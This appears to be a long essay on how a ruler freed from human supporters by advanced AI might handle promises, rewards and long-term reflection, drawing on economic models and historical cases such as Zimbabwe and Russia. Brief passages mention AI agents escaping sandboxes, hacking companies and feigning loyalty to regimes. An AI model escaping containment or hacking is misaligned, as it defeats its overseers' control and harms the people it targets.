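The comparison also shows why the second reason matters so much. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both autocracies earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, public services expanded quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler depended on taxing a productive population.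 Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt pushes rulers to build welfare states, as it did in Oman.

Two countries are too few to settle the question, and their rulers may have differed in character. Still, the contrast fits the payment formula, in which rulers pay people because those people could help remove them. Drago and Laine doubt that the Omani outcome would last under advanced AI. A regime that had bought off its people could always return to repression, and better surveillance and weapons would make that safer for the regime.

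Rulers might reach this position without a coup. "Gradual Disempowerment," a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen. As AI replaces human work and thought, people lose the influence they have through voting and choosing what to buy. They also lose the less visible influence they have because institutions can't function without them. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely, since wealth can buy cultural influence.

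*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The assumption seems especially doubtful when those people are the ruler's own supporters, who are well placed to interrupt progress and, as the Chinese officials did, may have a strong motive to do so.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a ruler could lose control along with everyone else. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents may break the law or undermine the regime, and they can only simulate the loyalty these regimes depend on. Automation would also leave more citizens redundant and resentful. A ruler who had dismissed the human staff would lack the people most likely to notice that the AI agents were disobeying.

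*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues nearly the opposite, that regimes could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI than from people. The disagreement is mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its controllers intend. Simulated loyalty would be enough for a ruler if it never failed, but present systems are not that dependable. By October 2026, AI agents had escaped from their sandboxes, hacked companies and probed government websites, and even Steckler thinks this warrants serious concern. A ruler who relied on such agents alone would take a considerable risk, and a careful one would probably keep some human supporters longer than the technology required.

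### What a freed ruler could take back

An actor therefore depends on supporters most at the beginning, when it is making promises and handing out assets. If AI later frees it from needing them, the actor can break any promises it hasn't yet kept. Whether it can recover what it has given away depends on the asset.

Salaries are not a serious problem, because supporters will have spent most of the money without settling anything important. Offices are fairly easy to take back, because a ruler who controls a governor's machine police can remove the governor at any time. Land is harder to recover. If a general receives a province and sells plots to a million settlers, the ruler can depose the general but would have to evict the settlers to get the province back.

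A ruler would find it hardest to take back assets that let their owner resist. A supporter who received a copy of a powerful AI model could hide more copies, and the ruler could never be sure they had found them all. Retaking a territory with its own automated defences might take more resources than it was worth. The same might be true of a star system, if MacAskill is right that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer.

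Money could also become a source of independent power. Drago and Laine argue that once money can buy superhuman labour directly, people who already own a lot of capital will have a permanent advantage. They imagine descendants who owe their family's position to an uncle on OpenAI's technical staff. This assumes that property rights survive. A dominant actor could confiscate a fortune, though that would be harder if the owner had already spent it on computing power and guards.

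Economic growth would make some early payments less important. Suppose the actor's revenue doubled every year and the actor paid supporters a tenth of it for ten years. Those payments would total only about a tenth of the eleventh year's revenue. A supporter who had instead obtained a permanent right to a tenth of the revenue would keep collecting that share, however large the economy became.

Supporters might also use AI to protect their rewards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. Supporters with enough leverage could insist that the AI systems enforcing the ruler's authority also guarantee their rewards. The ruler would then be unable to take those rewards back, even if the supporters' help were no longer needed.

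### Whether a freed ruler would reflect

A ruler who needed no supporters would at least have time for moral reflection. No defection could bring the ruler down, so nobody could demand early rewards, and a rival would gain nothing by promising to hand out the resources the ruler was holding in reserve.

Replacing supporters with AI would remove one reason for a ruler to hurry, but it wouldn't give the ruler a reason to reflect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects leaders with small, loyal coalitions to keep the values they started with. MacAskill's doubts about dictators also become more serious, because supporters can challenge a ruler's decisions as well as demand money. A general who refuses an order, for example, may force the ruler to justify it. AI advisers might raise better objections than a nervous minister would, but the ruler could stop asking for them at any time.

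The public might not push for reflection either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future America that still holds elections, but where the candidate offering the most attractive material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose where money is invested and shape what everyone else believes.

Oil states offer some indirect evidence about what happens when a government no longer needs its people's money. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and working courts, long before it found oil. It now has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

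Norway's government was never as free as a dominant actor might be, because voters could always remove it. But its experience suggests that a government that suddenly becomes more independent mostly keeps the habits and institutions it already has. Anyone who wanted a dominant actor to reflect would probably have to impose that obligation while the actor still needed supporters, some of whom would be demanding early rewards instead.

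## Why supporters would not accept a promise of later payment

An actor that wanted to reflect for a century could promise its supporters a generous share of everything at the end if they waited. Supporters with the power to refuse might do so even if they weren't especially greedy. They may expect the actor to break its promise once it no longer needs them. They may all be willing to wait, but for different lengths of time, which can leave the group unable to keep to its own plans. Or each may worry that the others will use up the shared resources first. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others and may make them worse.

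### Promises made under pressure

A *commitment problem* is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. It can lead even a perfectly patient person to demand early payment. Suppose an actor offers an engineer 100 units in ten years, and she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance it will pay. Even if she doesn't mind waiting, the offer is worth only 10 units to her, so she should prefer 11 units today. In the payment formula, patient supporters were cheap to keep only because the leader paid them something every round.

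*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this problem to explain why rich elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. In its model, a rich minority governs a poor majority, who could overthrow the government only in occasional, random years of unrest. In such a year the elite can hand out money or extend the vote. The poor know that the money will stop when the unrest does, because the elite will then have no reason to pay. Having the vote lets the poor set taxes in quiet years too.

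Suppose the elite can transfer at most 10 units a year to the poor, a revolution would be worth 50 units to the poor after allowing for the damage, and the discount factor is 0.9. If unrest comes one year in ten and the elite pays only during unrest, the payments are worth 10 units now and about 9 more over all later years. That is far less than 50, so the poor would revolt if offered only these payments. Giving them the vote would bring them 10 units every year, worth 100 today, so they would accept it. If unrest came every other year, payments during unrest would be worth 55, and the elite could keep power without extending the vote.

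People who can make trouble often need a permanent guarantee less, because they can enforce the promise themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck while real power stayed with a narrow elite. In Britain and France, where workers were less organised, elites extended the vote.

Their British evidence is mostly about timing. The reform of 1832 followed two decades of riots, and Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Lord John Russell tried several times to widen the vote further in the 1850s, when the country was calmer, but the House of Commons saw no need. It agreed in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8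 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, although a world war came in between.

Other possible explanations are that elites came to believe in equality or that politicians wanted grateful new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values largely explain votes for women, but they doubt that values explain votes for poor men, because Enlightenment ideas had been circulating for decades before most of the reforms. Vote-seeking also does not fit the 1867 reform very well. Disraeli's Conservatives, who passed it, increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns, where they were weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where they were strong. They lost the next election. The case that fear of revolution drove the reforms seems reasonably good, though it depends on a handful of countries and on historians' judgments about motives.

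One of the model's weaker assumptions is that an elite can't take the vote back. Giving people power protects them only if they can defend it later. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but a law of 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup the following year.

Supporters of a dominant actor could be in a worse position than the British poor, because they might have leverage only while the actor was rising. In the example above, a promise to people who can never threaten the actor again is worth only the 10 units they receive on the day. Supporters would do better to ask for something the actor couldn't take back, such as an asset they could defend, an office with its own armed forces, or a veto over later decisions.

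### A court that can remove the leader

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) looked for a way to make such promises believable. He imagined an island whose ruler collects steady revenue. Challengers arrive at random, and she needs captains to fight each one. Fighting is costly, so they will do it only if they expect payment afterwards. Between battles she can govern without them, so she may be tempted to keep the money.

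If a leader cheats a captain, the consequences depend on who finds out. An *absolute* leader deals with each captain separately, so if she cheats one, that captain leaves and the rest carry on as before. Other leaders have a *court*, where captains meet and would notice if one of them had a grievance or stopped coming. If a leader with a court cheats one captain, she loses the trust of all of them. Myerson calls the court weak if its members can only refuse to fight when the next challenger arrives, and strong if they can bring the leader down immediately.

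In his numerical example, the island yields 90 units per period, a challenger arrives once every five periods on average, and everyone discounts the future at 5 percent. When leaders compete for power, each ends up with 30 captains and has to pay them 75 of the 90 units. If a leader keeps paying, the expected value of her position is 100 units, after allowing for discounting and the risk of defeat. If she has a weak court and cheats her captains, she keeps all 90 units per period until the next challenger overthrows her, which is worth 360. The captains can work this out, so they never join her. A strong court would remove her as soon as she cheated, so she would gain nothing by cheating and the captains can believe her promise.

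Myerson also worked out the largest share of revenue that a leader with a weak court can believably promise. Against an equally strong rival, it is 40 percent in this example. If challengers came once in a hundred periods, it would be about 8 percent, and it falls towards zero as challenges become rarer still. In selectorate theory, security let a leader pay her supporters less in each round. But it also makes her promises of later payment less believable, because supporters can punish her only when she is in danger. An actor close to permanent dominance could believably promise almost nothing unless its supporters could remove it without a challenger's help.

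Leaders may therefore gain from accepting a court that can depose them. The English Crown, for example, gained by accepting limits on its power. Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* recounts that once lenders were confident the Crown would repay its debts, it could borrow far more, at a much lower cost. Firmer property rights and a growing economy also helped. But the limits have to be real. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and so empower people who could challenge the leader. By that standard, an advisory board that controlled nothing would not reassure supporters.

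Myerson points out that the members of a strong court can use their hold over the leader to protect not only their salaries but any rule whose violation they would all treat as a betrayal, including a written constitution. They could perhaps enforce an agreement to leave most resources alone until deliberation had finished and to pay supporters afterwards. New members can also replace those who retire, as a reflection lasting centuries would require. But the court's power depends on a shared expectation of what the leader owes, and the members might come to expect more. In Myerson's model, a court could also insist on dividing all the revenue equally among its members.

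Stalin and Ivan the Terrible don't fit this theory well, because both turned on their own courtiers. Myerson treats them as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. That may be fair for most of history, because regimes eventually face new challengers and need loyal captains again, but it is less reassuring about an actor that needs to deceive its supporters only once.

AI systems that could fight and administer would also threaten the court directly, because the leader could use them to replace its members. Myerson notes that courtiers have to control whom the leader recruits, because a leader who could freely find new supporters would have no reason to reward the old ones. Once such systems existed, the court could keep its power only if that power did not depend on its members' work. For example, the AI systems that run the army might be built to refuse major orders that the court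 had not approved. The courtiers would have to insist on this before the systems were finished, and they would need some way to check that the leader hadn't built a second set without this restriction.

### When supporters disagree about how long to wait

Even if such a court exists and its members trust the leader and one another, they still have to decide together when to take their rewards, and some may be more patient than others. A 70-year-old official and a 30-year-old engineer, for example, could easily disagree about a twenty-year delay.

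In a court of two members with equal influence, one might have a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. Suppose they choose the option with the highest average value to them. Their average weight is 1 for a unit today, 0.7 for a unit in one year, and 0.53 for a unit in two years. If they can have 10 units now or 13.5 in a year, they take the 10, because the later reward is worth 13.5 × 0.7 = 9.45 to them today.

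Now suppose they make the same choice a year ahead, between 10 units in one year and 13.5 in two. The earlier reward is worth 7.0 to them and the later one about 7.16, so they plan to wait. A year later, they face the original choice again and take the 10. If somebody offers them the choice every year, they will take the earlier reward each time while planning to wait the next time.

Neither member has changed their mind, since the impatient one would always take the 10 and the patient one would always wait. But the impatient member cares very little about anything two years away, so the patient member has more say over distant plans than over immediate ones. Economists call this pattern *present bias*. A court could therefore sincerely vote for a long reflection starting in ten years and then, ten years later, vote to start handing out rewards instead.

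This happens with other numbers and other ways of combining preferences. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2015) proved that any method of combining the preferences of members who differ in patience is inconsistent over time, in the paper's sense, unless it follows a single member's patience or ignores a plan that everyone prefers. Adding up these members' preferences always produces present bias.

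Voting has a different problem, because the group may have no settled preference. The table adapts Jackson and Yariv's example of three members who value money equally but differ in patience. It lists the value of three spending plans to each member.

| Plan (units in years 1, 2 and 3) | Member who cares only about year 1 (δ = 0) | Fairly impatient member (δ = 0.5) | Perfectly patient member (δ = 1) |
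|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Two of the three members prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three plans adopted. If the leader chaired the meetings, she would have a lot of influence over a court meant to restrain her.

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv had sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, each make 38 choices between plans for a group of three people. After each round, the experimenters paired the subjects at random and paid each one as a member of the group that the other had chosen for, so the subjects' choices affected other people's real payments.

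The experiment used blue, red and grey tokens to represent three periods, so nobody had to wait for a payment. Each group member had an exchange rate for each colour. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. These rates let the experimenters set exactly how patient each member was. Some subjects saw the tokens and others saw only what each plan was worth to each member, but they all chose in much the same way.

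In one case, subjects chose between an early plan and a later plan for a group of three. One member was impatient, with a discount factor of 0.2, and another was patient, with a discount factor of 0.9. The early plan was worth 105 to each of them, while the later plan was worth 32 to the impatient member and 144 to the patient one. When both plans were moved one period further away, the early plan was worth 21 to the impatient member and 95 to the patient one, and the later plan was worth 6 and 130. The third member got 80 every time. More than a third of subjects picked the early plan in the first choice and the later plan in the second, as someone who added up the members' payoffs would.

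Across all the choices testing this, 75 percent of the 60 subjects were present-biased and only one was consistent over time. The rest were future-biased or mixed. Random clicking would almost never produce so many present-biased subjects. Just under a third of subjects behaved as if they cared only about the total payoff, while the others also disliked unequal payoffs. But the subjects were students dividing small sums among strangers. Supporters bargaining over their own rewards might behave differently, and the experiment doesn't show whether people who had planned to wait would abandon the plan when the time came.

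Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem implicitly assumes the group judges the future the same way every year, with each member's influence staying constant. A group can keep to its plans if the influence of impatient members shrinks at the right rate. In the two-member example, the impatient member's share of influence would have to fall from 50 percent to about 36 percent after one year. Waiting would then be worth 10.2 and not waiting 10, so the pair would wait as planned. After ten years, the impatient member's share would be down to 0.3 percent.

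That may be a fair bargain, because impatient members get more of what they want in the early years. But they would have to give up nearly all their influence later, when they would have strong reason to keep it. The same commitment problem would then arise between supporters, and the patient ones would need a way to hold the impatient ones to the deal.

Fixed property shares might avoid this by letting patient people wait, but only if everyone expects the division to last. Millner and Heal imagine sixty-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune together. A planner can divide the money equally and let each twin spend her share at her own pace. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of hers. A planner who again gave the twins equal weight would then want to move some of Bertha's savings to Ada. If Bertha expected that, she would have less reason to save.

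### Taking from the treasury before others do

Bertha's problem is worse when nobody owns a fixed share and everyone can draw on the same fund. *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell 1999) models a country with weak legal and political institutions, where several powerful groups can draw on the whole country's capital through the government's budget. In the model, when there is a windfall, such as a jump in export prices, the groups increase what they take more than proportionately, and growth slows.

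In a simplified example of how this can happen, two groups share a fund of 1,000 units that earns 10 percent a year. Either group can move money into a private account that earns only 4 percent but that the other group can't touch. If each group takes 6 percent of the fund a year, the money the other leaves in the fund earns it only 4 percent, the same as in a private account, so neither gains by moving more out or leaving more in. In the first year, each group takes 60 units, or 120 together, while the fund earns 100, so the fund shrinks by 20.

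Then a windfall raises the fund's return to 14 percent, an extra 40 units a year. Takings settle again only when money left in the fund still earns each group 4 percent after the other group's takings, so each group must now take 10 percent of the fund, or 100 units. Their combined takings have risen by 80 units, twice the size of the windfall, so the fund runs out faster, shrinking by 60 units a year instead of 20.

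With five groups, the same calculation gives an increase of 50 units instead of 80, and the fund keeps growing. This agrees with Lane and Tornell's finding that growth is faster and the response to windfalls is milder when power is less concentrated. A single ruler with no rival claimants would have no reason to grab. The most dangerous arrangement in this example is a small number of powerful groups, and the supporters of a dominant actor might well fit that description.

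When two groups share the fund, both keep taking heavily from it because each expects the other to do so. If each instead trusted the other to take only what it needed for current spending, both could leave the rest in the fund, where it earns more.

Real windfalls offer suggestive evidence. An oil exporter that expected high prices to end would normally save part of the extra income. This would improve its current account, which is roughly the difference between what a country earns and what it spends. Tornell and Lane, in *Are Windfalls a Curse?*, report that in several countries the current account got worse after export prices rose temporarily relative to import prices. They argue that a government with unified control over its budget would spread its spending over time, while one with several claimants would overspend.

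A country might also sensibly run down its current account to invest heavily. But many of these countries grew no faster after the boom, which makes that explanation less likely. Optimism is harder to rule out, because a finance minister who thought high prices would last might overspend without any pressure from rival groups.

Advanced AI could bring a much larger windfall than any oil boom, and resources held back for a long reflection would closely resemble a common fund. This is a problem for Myerson's solution, in which supporters need the power to remove the leader in order to believe her promises. If their position also lets each of them draw on the reserve, they may empty it before the reflection is over. A court would need the power to punish the leader but no access to the money, a separation that some oil states attempt with savings funds.

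### Zimbabwe's war veterans

In Zimbabwe, supporters waited a long time for their reward and then insisted on it. By independence in 1980, about 60,000 men and women had served as guerrillas in the country's two liberation armies, according to Human Rights Watch (2002). Many people expected the new government to redistribute land from white commercial farmers. It was slow to do so, and in the 1980s and 1990s its security forces often removed people who had occupied land.

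By 1997 the veterans had been waiting for 17 years. In August the government opened an inquiry into abuses of the veterans' payment system. Veterans led by Chenjerai Hunzvi marched on government offices and demonstrated at the national war cemetery. In September President Robert Mugabe gave way and promised each veteran a single payment of Z$50,000, worth between US$3,000 and US$4,000, and a pension of Z$2,000 a month for life.

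The government had not budgeted for the war veterans' package. Africa Confidential's *Forgotten fighters* (1997) reported that the World Bank withdrew a US$62.5 million credit in October, mainly because it worried about how the government would finance a package that might cost Z$4 billion. According to Sedze (2022), in *Paying new war vets puts the economy at grave risk*, the Zimbabwe dollar lost 75 percent of its value on 14 November. The Standard's *Fresh war veterans pay outs ill advised* gives 72 percent and dates the fall to 17 November. The stock exchange had a record one-day fall of 7.3 percent later that week.

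Mugabe then tried to delay some of the payment. Mail & Guardian's *Zim market dives again* (1997) reported that on 21 November he urged the veterans to accept government bonds instead of cash and said they had agreed to this as one method of payment. The bonds were a promise of later payment from a government whose currency had just collapsed.

The government was slower to provide the land it had promised. Also in November 1997, it published a list of about 1,471 farms that it intended to buy compulsorily, but the owners challenged the purchases in court. Larger occupations followed over the next year, though the government still left most white farmers undisturbed.

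That changed in 2000. Mugabe's party had just lost a referendum on a new constitution and faced a new opposition movement and an upcoming parliamentary election. Veterans led invasions of farms across the country. The Mail & Guardian reports that the authorities allowed the invasions and later expropriated many of the farms. By the end of the decade, the number of white farmers had fallen from 4,500 to about 400. Much of the land fell out of use because its new owners often couldn't afford to farm it. Human Rights Watch found that ruling-party militias, often led by veterans, had attacked farm owners and workers, and it doubted that the landless poor had benefited much.

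The commitment problem fits part of this history well. The veterans got much more once they could threaten the president than they had while waiting quietly. They took cash first, then occupied land when the legal route stalled. A later government could have cut their pensions, but removing the new occupants from thousands of farms would have been much harder.

It is less clear whether the veterans forced Mugabe to act, especially in 2000. The 1997 payments did so much harm to his own government that it's hard to believe he would have chosen them freely. But the invasions helped his party by punishing farmers and intimidating farm workers, many of whom supported the opposition, just before an election. Rupiya, an analyst, told ReliefWeb at the time that only a small faction of veterans was taking part and that the government had deliberately inflamed the land issue. If so, Mugabe was using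 his supporters at least as much as he was rewarding them.

Selby, in *Radical Realignments*, puts the turning point earlier. He argues that the alliance between white farmers and the state had broken down beyond repair by the late 1990s, and that the farmers' opposition in the referendum was a symptom of that breakdown. He gives a role to the veterans, but also to black business interests that also wanted change within the ruling party, and to a worsening economy that increased the demand for land. His explanation seems better than one based on the veterans alone, since land occupations had begun long before 1997.

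The size of the currency crash is also uncertain evidence about the cost of paying them, because the list of farms came out in the same month and investors may have feared for property rights as well as the budget. But the government had already lost its World Bank credit over the unfunded package before the crash or the list.

The payments did not end the veterans' demands. Andrew Ndlovu, a former official of their association, has told the Zimbabwean news outlet CITE that the government still owes each veteran Z$450,000 from the 1997 agreement, nine times the payment newspapers reported at the time. Sedze puts the number of veterans in the original campaign at about 50,000. In 2022 the government prepared to pay lump sums and pensions to another 160,000 people, including wartime collaborators and former political prisoners.

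## How promised programmes become hard to reverse

Much like Zimbabwe's veterans, American veterans of the Civil War organised to demand further improvements after Congress made their pensions more generous. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, uses this example from the sociologist Theda Skocpol to illustrate *policy feedback*. A policy changes who organises, what they want and how much influence they have, and those changes affect later policy.

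Some of a dominant actor's supporters will care more about a promised programme than about spoils. An engineer, for example, may have joined because the actor promised to cure ageing or settle Mars. The actor might hope to start the programme at once to keep the engineer happy, and leave the final decision to later deliberation. But policy feedback is a reason to doubt that the decision would still be open by then.

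### How a programme gains defenders

In the simplest kind of feedback, people who receive something have a reason to defend it. Programmes can also make it easier for them to organise. In Sweden, the government let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. Countries that adopted this design ended up with a larger share of workers in unions. Gaps in a programme can also help people organise. Public health cover for older Americans was inadequate, so the American Association of Retired Persons could attract members by selling them insurance, and it grew into a lobby for the elderly unmatched in any other country.

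Governments also come to depend on the people who carry out their programmes. Pierson notes that regulators often need information and skilled staff that only the regulated industry has, which gives the industry more say over the rules. A dominant actor that hired a company to run its life-extension clinics could become dependent on that company in the same way if no one else knew how to run them.

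A programme's most important defenders are probably ordinary people who have arranged their lives around it. After the Second World War, American housing and transport policies encouraged millions of people to buy homes and build businesses in the suburbs. These investments later limited what governments could do about issues as different as energy and school desegregation, which nobody had voted on when the roads were built.

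Pensions are Pierson's clearest case. In the American Social Security system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners and expect the next generation to pay for them. Suppose each worker pays $100 a month. If the government replaced the system with private savings, workers would have to keep paying $100 for their parents while saving another $100 for themselves. This double payment made privatisation unthinkable under Ronald Reagan. Margaret Thatcher was able to shift much of Britain's retirement provision to the private sector, because Conservative and Labour governments had alternated in the 1960s and 1970s and the country never developed a mature pension scheme linked to earnings.

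New policies can also mobilise their opponents. The American regulations of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, so companies with little else in common lobbied together against them. Pierson did not claim to know how common any of these effects were, since most of the research consisted of persuasive examples. But he expected feedback to matter most where interest groups were not yet well established, because a small early advantage tends to grow. A society that AI had just transformed might well fit that description, with new industries and few organisations representing the people in them.

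### A model of why policies last

The usual explanation for why policies last is that interest groups defend them. Coate and Morris (1995) point out in *Policy Persistence* that this does not show that the earlier decision to introduce a policy made a difference. If farmers are organised well enough to defend a subsidy, they were presumably organised well enough to obtain it, so it would exist today even if an earlier government had not introduced it. A full explanation also has to identify what the earlier decision changed.

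Their answer is that people spend money to benefit from a policy and can't get it back. The model has two periods and one firm, which can operate in sector A or sector B. The government can subsidise sector B. In the second period, the firm can pay an official to provide the subsidy. The official cares about his own income and the country's total wealth.

The following numbers satisfy the model's assumptions. The firm earns 10 per period in sector A. In sector B it earns 16 with the subsidy and 6 without it. Each move between sectors costs the firm 3, and the subsidy costs the public 12 in any period when the firm uses it. The official will accept a loss of half a unit to the country for each unit he receives.

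| At the start of the second period | Firm is in sector A | Firm is in sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Most the firm would pay for the subsidy | 3 | 9 |
| Country's loss if the official grants it | 9 | 3 |
| Least the official would accept | 18 | 6 |
| Outcome | He refuses | He grants it |

A firm in sector A would gain only 3 from the subsidy, because it would have to pay to move before it could earn the 16. A firm already in sector B would gain 9, because without the subsidy it would have to pay to move back and would be left with 7. The official's price is also lower when the firm is in sector B, because the subsidy then reduces the country's wealth by less. After counting the firm's profits, the moving cost and the public's bill, the subsidy would reduce that wealth from 10 to 1 with the firm in sector A, but only from 7 to 4 with the firm in sector B.

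The government's choice in the first period decides which column applies. If it offers the subsidy, a firm that starts in sector A will move to sector B, because it can expect to earn 23 over the two periods after paying the official, compared with 20 if it stays. If the government doesn't offer the subsidy, even a firm that starts in sector B will leave. The country therefore has the subsidy in the second period only if it had it in the first. If the subsidy is repealed, a firm that moved must spend 3 to leave sector B, on top of the 3 it spent to enter. It would have spent neither if the government had refused the subsidy at the outset.

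The whole result depends on the cost of moving. If moving were free, the firm would offer 6 whichever sector it was in and the official would want 12, so he would always refuse. In this example, he grants the subsidy to a firm in sector B if moving costs at least 2. By analogy, a dominant actor could cancel a programme of cash grants more easily than a programme that had persuaded people to emigrate, retrain for ten years or have children.

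Persistence can also prevent good temporary policies. Suppose that having the firm in sector B is worth 13 to the public, but only in the first period. A subsidy for that period alone would leave the public 1 unit better off and the firm no worse off. But the public expects the subsidy to continue, and if it did, they would be 11 units worse off over both periods. They would therefore do better to refuse it, which they can do in the model by voting out any incumbent who introduces it. An actor that took the long reflection seriously might likewise have to turn down a useful programme because it couldn't promise to end it.

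Coate and Morris say their result needs an official who is somewhat corrupt but not entirely so. An official who cared only about the country's wealth would end the subsidy, and one who cared only about his own income would sell it regardless of what had happened before. The public must also be too poorly organised to make a counter-offer. A ruler who no longer needed supporters would have less reason to accept the firm's money, so this kind of persistence should weaken as AI replaces supporters. Programmes would still persist where repeal did more harm than good. For example, even an incorruptible ruler might keep a settlement that should never have existed, because evicting a million people would be worse.

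Other explanations don't require anyone to have spent anything. People may fight harder to keep a benefit than they would have fought to gain it. Coate and Morris also describe an argument by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik about uncertainty. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty know that they would gain. The other 60 know only that 15 of them would gain and 45 would lose the same amount, so each expects to lose and votes against it. If the government introduces the reform anyway, 15 of the 60 discover that they have gained, and a majority of 55 now votes to keep it. A trial of a new programme can therefore create a majority for keeping it just by showing people whether they gain or lose.

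Supporters might even prefer a wasteful programme. In *Inefficient Redistribution*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) ask why governments often help a group in ways that cost more than cash would. They argue that if a group's influence depends on its size and nobody can guarantee future policy, its members want help that keeps people in the group. A farming subsidy does this because only people who farm can collect it, whereas a farmer who received a lump sum could leave farming. The argument is weaker if AI makes a group's size matter less to a ruler.

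### How often governments keep promises and end programmes

A promised programme can persist only if somebody carries out the promise. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) tracks 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries, counting only pledges specific enough to check. Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59 percent. The paper suggests that most people are too cynical about politicians' promises. In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep them.

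Some of those pledges were to leave things as they were, and governments kept 89 percent of these. Without such pledges, the figure for governing parties falls to about 56 percent. The count also treats a minor regulation and a major tax reform as one pledge each, so it can't show whether governments kept the promises that mattered most to their supporters.

Sharing power made parties much less likely to fulfil their pledges. British governments, all single-party majorities, at least partly fulfilled 86 percent of theirs. After allowing for other differences, the odds that a party in a coalition would fulfil a pledge were about a third of those for a party governing alone with a majority. A dominant actor would have fewer partners to satisfy than any of these governments, so it could probably carry out most of what it had promised, although it wouldn't have to fear losing an election if it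 didn't.

The best evidence on whether policies last once adopted comes from American referendums. A policy that wins 50.5 percent of the vote probably starts with about as much organised support as one that wins 49.5 percent, so comparing the two roughly isolates the effect of adoption. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) gives the abstract of a study that made this comparison for more than 800 state policies since 1900. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

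This largely answers Coate and Morris's challenge, because it shows that the earlier decision itself made a difference. An effect of 100 points would have meant that every narrow winner survived and no narrow loser passed later. The actual effect is well below that, so many of these decisions did not determine the later outcome.

Many federal programmes don't last. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that people think of government programmes as immortal because they remember Social Security and the interstate highways and forget the programmes that ended. He cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between 34 and 40 percent would end or change form within the decade. Programmes are most vulnerable during those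 years, perhaps because fewer people have arranged their lives around them.

An actor that wanted to keep a programme temporary might write an expiry date into it. The US Congress has put expiry dates on some very large tax cuts, mainly to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. Most of the cuts it passed in 2001 and 2003 were due to expire by the end of 2010. Congress extended them for two years, and in January 2013 it made them permanent for all but the highest earners. The 2017 tax law gave corporations a permanent cut, but most of its cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025. Congress made most of those permanent in July 2025.

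Expiry dates therefore did little to stop these policies from lasting. By the time each date arrived, taxpayers had grown used to the lower rates, and politicians could describe expiry as a tax increase. The dates did help in 2013, when the top rate of income tax went back up. President Obama could insist on that largely because every cut would have lapsed if Congress had done nothing. An expiry date seems to help most when someone with power is prepared to let the programme end.

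### Russia's mass privatisation

Reformers sometimes want a policy to be hard to reverse. Coate and Morris quote Rodrik's argument that a reform is more likely to survive if private investors respond strongly to it, because their investments give them an interest in defending it. Russia's privatisation of 1992 to 1994 was an attempt to create such interests quickly in a country where independent business groups barely existed.

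Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, and his advisers expected opposition from parliament, the old industrial ministries and the Communists, and thought they might have little time. A slow, careful sale of each factory would have left most of industry in state hands if the reformers lost power, so they chose a method that could transfer thousands of firms at once. From October 1992 the government issued every citizen, for a small fee, a voucher that could be exchanged for shares. To win over the people best placed to obstruct the sales, it also let managers and workers buy large stakes in their own firms on easy terms, and in most firms they ended up with a majority. By mid-1994 about 15,000 medium and large firms had become mostly privately owned.

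The new ownership faced its first serious test when the Communists won the most seats in the parliamentary election of December 1995 and their leader, Gennady Zyuganov, reached the final round of the presidential election the following summer. Boris Yeltsin won, and no general renationalisation followed, as the designers had hoped. It's hard to know how much the millions of new shareholders contributed to this outcome, since many had sold their vouchers cheaply or held shares that paid them nothing.

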